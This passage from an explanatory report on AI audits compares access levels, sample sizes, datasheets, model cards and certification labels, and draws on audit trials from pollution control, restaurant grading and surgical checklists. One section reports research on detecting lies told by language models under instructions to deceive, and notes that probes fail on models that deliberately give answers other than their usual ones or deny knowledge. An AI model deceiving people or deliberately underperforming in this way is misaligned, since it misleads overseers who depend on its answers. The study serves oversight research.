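An auditor could reverse the burden of proof and ask for evidence that the ratio is above 0.80, but this also takes a lot of data. With twice as many men as women, and 40% of the men selected, a tool with a ratio of 0.90 would need about 2,100 applicants before the whole confidence interval lay above 0.80. A small employer might never have that many. Statistics can show how much data each approach needs, but people still have to decide who should bear the consequences when there isn't enough.

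### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Auditors also look for rare but serious failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, and they may find none. Surgeons face the same problem when they report an operation without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if an event has not happened in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30.

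A chatbot with a true failure rate of p will pass 300 independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability is about 5% when p is 1%, so a chatbot with a perfect score could still fail about 10,000 times a day if people asked it a million questions a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 at the same 5% level, an auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, the auditor would need about three million.

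The tests also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor writes 15 versions of each of 20 questions, for a total of 300 tests. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to every version of a question, the auditor has effectively run only 20 tests, and the upper limit is about 14%. Readers can't check this if the audit report gives only the total number of tests.

### Whether the test matches real use

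Both calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Suppose the hiring tool selects 40% of men and 40% of women with unbroken careers, but only 15% of women with a career break. An auditor tests it on invented CVs, and 4% of the women's CVs include a career break. The tool selects 39% of the women overall, for an impact ratio of 0.98. Among real applicants, 32% of the women have had a career break, so the tool selects 32% of all the women and the ratio is 0.80. A larger test would not correct this, because adding more invented CVs of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong ratio.

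An audit can use historical data, meaning records of real decisions, or test data. Cen and Alur discussed this choice in connection with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. Historical data show what happened to actual applicants, but a new tool has none, and one employer's applicants may differ from another's. Test data are available before the tool can harm anyone, but somebody has to decide what a typical applicant looks like.

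An audit result for March's model may not apply to the model that replaced it in June. Even with the same model, an employer who interviews the top 10% of applicants may get a different impact ratio from one who interviews the top half. The product may also include filters or other safeguards that were absent from the test, as in Anthropic's agent tests of Opus 5.5. An audit report needs to state the version, settings and date, and somebody has to check them against what customers are using. The lineage record in IBM's FactSheet would make that check possible.

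In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) distinguished direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor judges whether it ran them properly. They favoured verification, partly because auditors may be less critical of tests they ran themselves, but acknowledged that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the practice well but also have a stake in it. An auditor doing verification has to ask where the company got its test cases, or a mistake like the one with career breaks will affect the audited result.

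Even a representative sample supports conclusions about other cases only if the system behaves the same way outside the audit. If the audited party is uncooperative, testing selected inputs cannot guarantee how the system behaves on others.

### What each kind of access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones are relevant, and they may miss unusual inputs that cause failures. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. If auditors find a failure, black-box access does little to help them trace its cause.

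Auditors with white-box access can search for inputs that make the model fail by using its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. This is often much more efficient than trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little more) to find out whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove are still there.

Inspecting a model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot changes its answers to please liberal or conservative users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect many answers and find no sign of this. With white-box access, the auditor can try to train a classifier to detect a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier succeeds, that is stronger evidence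 that the model isn't adapting its answers to those politics, although the classifiers may have failed because they were poor.

Casper and colleagues added another category, outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for instance, found hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. Companies worry that such access could lead to leaks of trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors could work through a restricted interface or at the company's offices, under confidentiality rules like those that financial auditors follow.

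In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a professional auditor of algorithms, disagrees with much of this. The blogger argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system should find the cause. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. The blogger uses all the historical data available to examine how the system treated actual people, rather than relying on invented inputs. In the blogger's view, if a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter.

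The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A company's full record of past decisions gives auditors more than black-box access and is closer to what Casper and colleagues called outside-the-box access. The two sides are also concerned with different failures. Historical data are well suited to measuring how a hiring tool treated thousands of women, but auditors can't use them to find a dangerous ability that no user has yet tried to use.

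Cen and Alur matched access to claims more systematically, by considering four things a company might let an auditor see. For the hiring tool, they would work roughly as follows:

- The training data could show that few of the people hired in the past were women, but not how the finished tool treats women.
- The training procedure could show what the developers told the model to predict, such as whom managers used to hire or who later did well in the job.
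- The model's skeleton, meaning its structure without the numbers set in training, could show that the applicant's sex is not one of its inputs. It could not rule out that the model infers sex from something else in the CV.
- The trained model could show what the tool does with a given CV, though not why the developers built it that way.

They concluded that auditors should have at least black-box access to the trained model. This access provides the evidence of outcomes needed to support claims about them, while exposing relatively few trade secrets and little private data. They allowed for further access where the audit's purpose calls for it.

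### How far data and computing power can replace access

These arguments don't say how much a given level of access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured it in simulated audits. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had. Their method has seven steps:

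1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe, a small model that takes in whatever the auditor may see and produces the auditor's answer. The researchers train it on cases for which they know the right answer.
4. Decide which resources to vary, and which amounts of each to try.
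5. Train and test a probe with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a badly designed probe doesn't make a resource look useless.
7. Connect the combinations that reach the same score, like contour lines on a map.

If the same contour line passes through a point with much access and little data and a point with little access and much data, an auditor can trade access for data or data for access. Only a researcher with every level of access and all the correct answers can draw this contour map, so it can guide audit rules but isn't a way to conduct an audit. Another audit method might also outperform the best probe with the same resources.

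For the fairness gap, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The hiring tool's gap is 0.08 (40% minus 32%), so the improvement from more data could determine whether an auditor notices such a gap. They explained that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information. This supports mathbabe's position for this kind of audit, though the classifiers had only five inputs each and were far simpler than commercial hiring software.

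Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect manipulation, where the developer reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. The score rose by 0.08 when they also had the raw number behind the prediction, by 0.06 with the last internal layer and by another 0.05 with the first. Using more queries improved detection, up to about 100 per model.

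The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The researchers took replies from an existing collection in which the models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model, when told to deceive, gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

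More data could partly replace access to an internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one internal layer and only 100 transcripts. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The amount of data needed to replace internal access varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that fixed one level of access for every model would therefore give some auditors more than they need and others too little. The contour maps show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with a single attempt should expect somewhat worse results.

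These results only partly support Casper and colleagues' view that looking inside a model is valuable, because most of the benefit in lie detection came from one layer. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, or the searches for hidden abilities that Casper and colleagues considered important.

The advantage of access also shrank on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user mentions a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. When a model under similar pressure deliberately chose a different answer from its usual one, the score was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. For probes that used internal layers, more data made performance on new lies slightly worse on average,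 possibly because the probes had overfitted to the original kind. An auditor who tested only one kind of lie could therefore honestly report near-perfect detection from a probe that does no better than chance on another kind.

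## Experiments on how documents and labels affect their readers

An accurate description of a bad dataset is useful only if a reader notices the problem and acts on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether 23 machine-learning engineers would do so, in one of the few controlled experiments on practitioners. All of them received a task and its data. Boyd randomly chose 11 to receive a datasheet as well, and the other 12 did not get one.

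### Engineers with and without a datasheet

The engineers had to plan a face recognition system for a national chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software that would first detect faces and later identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a set of photographs for this, and they thought aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens.

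Boyd had planted four ethical problems in the task:

- The people in the photographs might not have agreed to this use of their faces.
- The shops would collect data on customers, who also have a claim to privacy.
- Face recognition often works less well for women and people with darker skin. Boyd had picked the 171 photographs to make this worse, so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people.
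- Software that flags suspicious behaviour may lead to the punishment of people who have done nothing.

The datasheet mentioned only two of these problems. It stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented, though it didn't call the lack of consent an ethical issue.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. Four of those seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The other three did so while looking at the photographs or the task description, which all the engineers had.

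This difference is large, but the groups are very small, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that datasheets help. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven in about 22% of such experiments (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.22). An experiment would need about 40 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

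One engineer in the datasheet group never read the datasheet and raised no issue, even when asked directly. Excluding this person would improve the group's result to seven out of ten, but the comparison would no longer be between randomly assigned groups. Engineers who ignore a datasheet may be less interested in ethics to begin with, and nobody knows which of the 12 engineers who weren't given one would have ignored it too.

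Boyd also had to decide which remarks counted. Calling face recognition "scary" counted, but mentioning a troubling use of it without objecting did not. The screen recordings showed who had a datasheet, so this scoring was not blind, although Boyd reported that the ambiguous remarks did not change the totals. Both groups may also have noticed the problems equally often, but engineers without a datasheet may have kept quiet because they thought ethics was irrelevant to the task. Boyd argued that a datasheet would still serve its purpose if engineers learned from it that ethics was relevant.

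After the task, Boyd interviewed the engineers, asking increasingly direct questions and ending with one about ethical or legal issues. All 12 engineers without a datasheet raised at least one issue, five of them only after the direct question. A simple question therefore prompted many of the same concerns. Boyd suggested that employers could ask engineers about ethics at irregular intervals, so that answering "no" doesn't become a habit. This would add some of the questioning that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

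The recordings also show how a datasheet can change a reader's mind. One engineer joked through much of the document about not caring, but began to feel uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analysed the impact on the people pictured. Another engineer found the mere existence of a datasheet somewhat reassuring, but went on to read it critically. The developers of the 2050 Calculator similarly thought its openness had reassured people.

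The engineers found it harder to decide what to do. Few settled on an action while they worked, so Boyd could not properly compare the decisions of those with and without a datasheet. The four who considered replacing the photographs with another dataset all had a datasheet, but the only engineer who considered stopping the project did not. Many worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered acting on those concerns.

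The engineers also disagreed about how to correct the imbalance in the photographs. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two considered darkening the skin in existing pictures. One, who had a datasheet, dropped the idea because facial features differ too, while the other, who had none, looked for a way to automate it. Engineers could learn from a datasheet that the photographs were unbalanced, but they still had to decide what balance to aim for.

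### Redesigned cards

Many people who use AI models at work have no training in machine learning. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed a standard model card to ten experts. All ten doubted that such users would understand it or know how to act on it. The researchers then built an interactive card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences, dispute the model's answers and see how well it performed for particular groups, with a warning if a group was very small. The researchers wanted to encourage "productive skepticism", in which readers discover a model's limits by trying it out instead of relying on the developer's description.

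Crisan and colleagues had 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning try the interactive card in hour-long interviews, and 18 found it easier to read and understand than the standard one. However, all of them saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they saw a demonstration of the interactive card. The new card also had plainer language and a clearer layout, and participants preferred it even without the interactive features. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what readers like, but an analyst who finds a card easier to understand may still misunderstand the model.

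A more demanding test is to have readers use a document to argue for a decision. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) did this with 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. Their card condenses an impact assessment, a report on the benefits and risks of a particular use of AI, into short phrases and tables.

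Each participant used the card for one imaginary system and a full report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read licence plates in the supermarket's car park. The participants then wrote emails for or against the systems. Developers and compliance experts addressed theirs to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

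| Group | Email score with card | Email score with report | Time with card | Time with report | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. The gain of a point or more is large on a five-point scale and, according to a statistical test, very unlikely to be due to chance. Even members of the public, who scored lowest, did better with the card than developers or compliance experts did with the report.

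The scoring may have favoured the card, though. An email earned top marks if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and covered aspects such as risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card covers these same subjects under separate headings, so a participant could score well by going through them in order. The scoring also did not treat any recommendation as correct, so a well-argued email in favour of a harmful system could score 5. The experiment therefore measured how well people used the information, not whether they made the right decision.

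Some participants thought the card was too simple, and one developer suspected that something was missing from the big picture. Bogucka and colleagues did not recommend using it in place of the full report when a company has to prove it complies with the law. An auditor checking a claim on the card still needs the evidence behind it.

Several of the same researchers worked on *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which drafts the risk section of a model's documentation. It searches for risks in the model cards of similar models and in a database of real incidents, and a language model then adapts the results to the model being documented. Sixteen people helped to design the reports, and another 165 took part in two comparisons of the reports with the risk sections of ordinary model cards.

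In the smaller comparison, 50 developers saw both kinds of document and wrote to a manager for permission to use a model in hiring. They gave the RiskRAG report higher scores for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 out of 5, against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08), and 74% preferred it. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how easy the explanations were to understand or how relevant they were to the task.

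In the larger comparison, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for describing photographs or producing subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as the mislabelling of a Black couple as gorillas, along with either a RiskRAG report or the ordinary risk sections, and could change their choice. Everyone did this once with each kind of document, for different pairs of models.

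Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations for their choices after reading the RiskRAG report, according to scores from three of the researchers. Media professionals' explanations also improved, but not significantly. Most people changed their choice whichever document they read. Among developers, 82% did so after reading the RiskRAG report and 76% after reading the ordinary model card. Some may have been reacting to the incident, which they read about in both conditions.

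Rao and colleagues concluded that RiskRAG made people more cautious. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks. The drop was larger with RiskRAG than with the other document, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants' comments support the conclusion better than the confidence ratings do, because several participants described plans for extra testing or training. We don't know whether caution led to better choices, because the researchers paired models with comparable strengths and risks so that neither was the right answer.

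The studies of cards and reports all compared one document with another. They can help a company decide which format to use, but they cannot show how much better any document is than none, which was Boyd's question. In each case, the inventors of the new format also ran the test.

### Labels and certificates

Many people affected by AI will never read even a short card. A certification label shows them only an audit's verdict, as a small seal on the product. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about such labels and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match census figures. They used an existing Swiss label for digital services, which auditors award based on 35 criteria.

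The survey asked about imaginary AI systems with high stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans) and low stakes (choosing music, planning a route and comparing prices). The label significantly increased people's trust in both kinds of system and their willingness to use them. The effect was stronger when the stakes were high, which is also when the label's reliability matters most.

People may also believe that a label guarantees more than it does. Twenty of the 35 criteria behind the Swiss label concern security and data protection. In the interviews, Scharowski and colleagues found that a label could ease worries about data more readily than worries about a model's performance. A patient who sees the seal on a diagnostic tool may still take it as evidence that the diagnoses are accurate. In the early days of online shopping, Houston and Taylor found that a seal certifying a website's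 business and security practices raised customers' expectations of the products.

Labels can also affect products that don't carry them. In three studies, Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found that a simple label increased people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them, and that people who had seen labelled systems trusted unlabelled ones less. This loss of trust could pressure companies to submit to audits, but it could also hurt a small developer that has a safe product and can't afford an audit.

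It matters who awards the label, but people disagree about who should. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed strongly preferred independent audits, whereas *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between third-party certification and certification by the company itself.

All these results concern what people say about their trust and intentions. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, also measured a decision. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest as much of it as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers:

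- an AI adviser with no information about its quality;
- an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars;
- an AI adviser with a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof, that it follows clients' preferences;
- a certified human adviser.

Trust in the three AI advisers was almost the same, averaging 3.16 out of 5 for the one without any assurance, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one. Average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively, and did not differ significantly either. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified adviser and €50,000 with each of the other two. Tausch and colleagues suggested that a seal might influence people's behaviour without their awareness. But participants favoured certain round sums, so a few different answers could have moved the median a long way, and chance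 alone could explain the gap.

Verification made people feel they understood the adviser better, although the experiment didn't explain the method in detail or check what they had understood. That feeling may not be a benefit if it makes people less inclined to ask questions.

Several things may explain why the certificate had no effect here, unlike the labels in the other studies. The money was imaginary, so a bad adviser could not cost participants anything. Tausch and colleagues also cited an earlier experiment in which AI labels had no effect on trust, and a theory that labels help only when people's trust is already fairly low. They had told participants that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which may also have mattered. Many audits have the same limit, but a company trying to sell a product might prefer not to mention it.

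The participants' trust did respond strongly to the adviser's reported returns, which were less informative. At the end, the researchers told half of the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was much higher among those told of a gain, even though the researchers had named the state of the market as one cause of the returns.

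### When more trust is a good result

More trust is a good result only if the system deserves it. People who trust a system too much may rely on it when it is wrong, and those who trust it too little may reject a system that would have helped them. Psychologists call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is.

Whether a label improves calibration depends on the audit behind it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 diagnostic tools are unsafe, and that auditors label 72 of the 80 safe tools and 8 of the 20 unsafe ones. A hospital that picks a labelled tool at random has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe one, down from 20% without the label. Of the 20 tools without a label, 12 are unsafe, so the hospital is also right to distrust them. But if the auditors approve every tool, the chance of getting an unsafe one remains 20%, and the hospital may be less careful because of the label.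 Power warned about this empty comfort, and researchers who measured only trust would mistake it for a success.

Researchers could test whether labels help people choose well by showing participants good and bad systems of known quality, with labels from audits of known accuracy, and counting how often they accept the good systems and reject the bad ones. The same design would improve experiments on documents. Boyd's dataset had serious problems, so the engineers were right to object. The experiment did not include a sound dataset, so it could not show whether a datasheet also leads engineers to raise unfounded objections.

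### Ease of use and effect

Most tests of responsible-AI tools examine how easily people can use them, which is easier to study than whether they cause the change their designers wanted. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 such tools, including documentation templates, checklists and software. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative laboratory studies of usability, and few considered effectiveness. Companies may have done other tests internally, but outsiders deciding which tools to adopt or recommend cannot use the results.

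To establish that a datasheet works, for example, researchers would have to measure data misuse in a particular company and show that the datasheet had reduced it. Berman and colleagues acknowledged that measures for many of these goals don't exist yet, partly because people disagree about what terms such as fairness mean. They also warned that demanding proof too early could discourage new ideas.

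They recommended learning from education, where researchers also have to test methods that may work in one place and fail in another. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to judge evaluations of teaching methods, so that schools know which results to rely on. Responsible AI has no comparable public body, and individual tool designers seldom have the resources to run large trials.

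By this standard, the experiments on documents go further than many usability studies. Boyd observed what engineers noticed, and the tests of the Impact Assessment Card and RiskRAG measured how well people could use information to support a choice. But all of these were short sessions in which reading the document was part of the task and nobody's job or product was at stake. At work, an engineer may have an imminent launch date, a manager who has already promised the product to a customer, and no time set aside for reading. Ten of the 11 engineers in Boyd's datasheet group opened the document without encouragement, but a smaller share would probably do so under those conditions.

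A company could run a more realistic trial by giving datasheets to randomly chosen teams and recording which projects they changed, delayed or cancelled. Online platforms can measure whether a better model card affects how often people download a model. But neither outcome would show that documentation prevented harm, and a trial that measured harm directly would have to be very large. If one product in 100 caused serious harm and good documentation halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

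## Trials of audits and disclosure in other industries

Nobody has yet run a field trial of an AI audit regime as large as those in other industries, so people who recommend AI audits often argue from pollution control, finance or medicine. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 schemes for auditing or inspecting things such as company accounts, children's products and nursing homes, and reviewed research on what makes audits work. It concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI companies accountable unless lawmakers also design the institutions around them. The evidence from other industries ranges from a large randomised trial to before-and-after comparisons that other researchers dispute.

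### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. Originally, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

As safeguards, the regulator certified auditors, could ban those who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly US$480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and mostly gave them only a formal review.

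Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes there over two years:

- Assignment: the researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Pay: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of study funds, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
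- Re-checking: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Bonus: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that had kept the old arrangement. Those plants' auditors had reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, with most just below it. The colleges' re-checks found 59% of readings over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. Under the new arrangement, the gap was about 5 points.

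Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. But auditors under the new arrangement still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

More truthful reports also seem to have led to less pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants with the new arrangement. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no significant change in air pollution. The pollution result is less secure than the one on truthfulness because it depends partly on a few very high readings at comparison plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons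 to think the high readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many could cut their pollution a great deal and still break the law. They also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. In Bovens's terms, the trial gave a truthful account to a forum that was already imposing consequences, and the actors who responded were those likely to face serious ones.

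Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argued that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can pocket higher pay if nobody re-checks the work. Re-checking is weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. They warned that the effects might fade over time, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

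### Restaurant hygiene grades

The audit reports in Gujarat went to an expert regulator, whereas Los Angeles County tried to reach ordinary customers. In 1998 it introduced restaurant window cards showing the latest hygiene inspection result as a letter grade. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of how a simple disclosure can protect the public.

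Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, challenged the result on hospital admissions. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, so admissions there would have fallen anyway once it ended. The researchers found the same apparent effect when they applied the analysis to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading. In an earlier version of the paper, they also noted that a handful of outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, which makes false positives likely over a short period.

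Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. Admissions in Los Angeles had clearly fallen compared with central and northern California, but they conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern in these data. The data also don't show that the cards had no effect, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged that even better-designed comparisons could miss a substantial effect.

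There is better evidence that customers respond to simple warnings. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants in San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

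However, grades are reliable only if the inspections behind them are. *Fudging the Nudge*, based on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found flaws in how grading worked in practice. According to Raji and colleagues, such research has found that grades were inflated and inconsistent, and that grading took up time inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards. Rising scores may therefore partly reflect more lenient inspectors.

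Whether publication is compulsory also matters. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to an online grade in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to take part in the grading scheme.

### The surgical checklist

A surgical checklist has more in common with a datasheet, because both are forms meant to make professionals stop and think. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and discuss what might go wrong.

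Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards at eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told the leader where the hospital's existing practice was weak and visited to help with training. The share of patients who received all six of the safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

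The results were striking, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes at the same time might have caused them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted one, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

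Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had helped to develop the checklist, replied in the blog post *When checklists work and when they don't* that it was hard to conclude anything from the Ontario study because it covered too short a period and too many operations with almost no risk of death, such as eye surgery. The odds of death after the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are therefore compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth, which would matter a great deal across a whole province, but not with a reduction of nearly half, as at the eight hospitals.

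Gawande also suspected that many teams weren't really using the checklist. Almost all UK hospitals reported adopting it, but observers saw staff follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases. Urbach and colleagues cited a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and where deaths fell only among the patients in those operations. They added that selection probably explained much of this difference, as it would if staff skipped items in emergencies, when patients were most likely to die.

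In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a former surgeon and leading patient safety researcher, argued that the surgical checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient. That is hard to achieve in a place as hierarchical as an operating theatre, and a ministry cannot do it by announcing a requirement. Scotland took several years over its programme and had clinicians promote the checklist at every hospital. A study by Ramsay and colleagues, summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% reduction in surgical deaths, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. However, the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, which may explain some of the reduction.

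Poor implementation could plausibly explain Ontario's result, but without measurements of how staff used the checklist, the same explanation could be given for any disappointing study. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 introduced the checklist with a special intervention or educational programme, although the ministry did not require team training. Ontario also had less room for improvement. Its death rate before the checklist was below the rate that the eight hospitals reached afterwards, partly because about 61% of its operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% of theirs. Among the four of the eight hospitals that were in rich countries, the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, found mixed results.

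### Applying the evidence to AI

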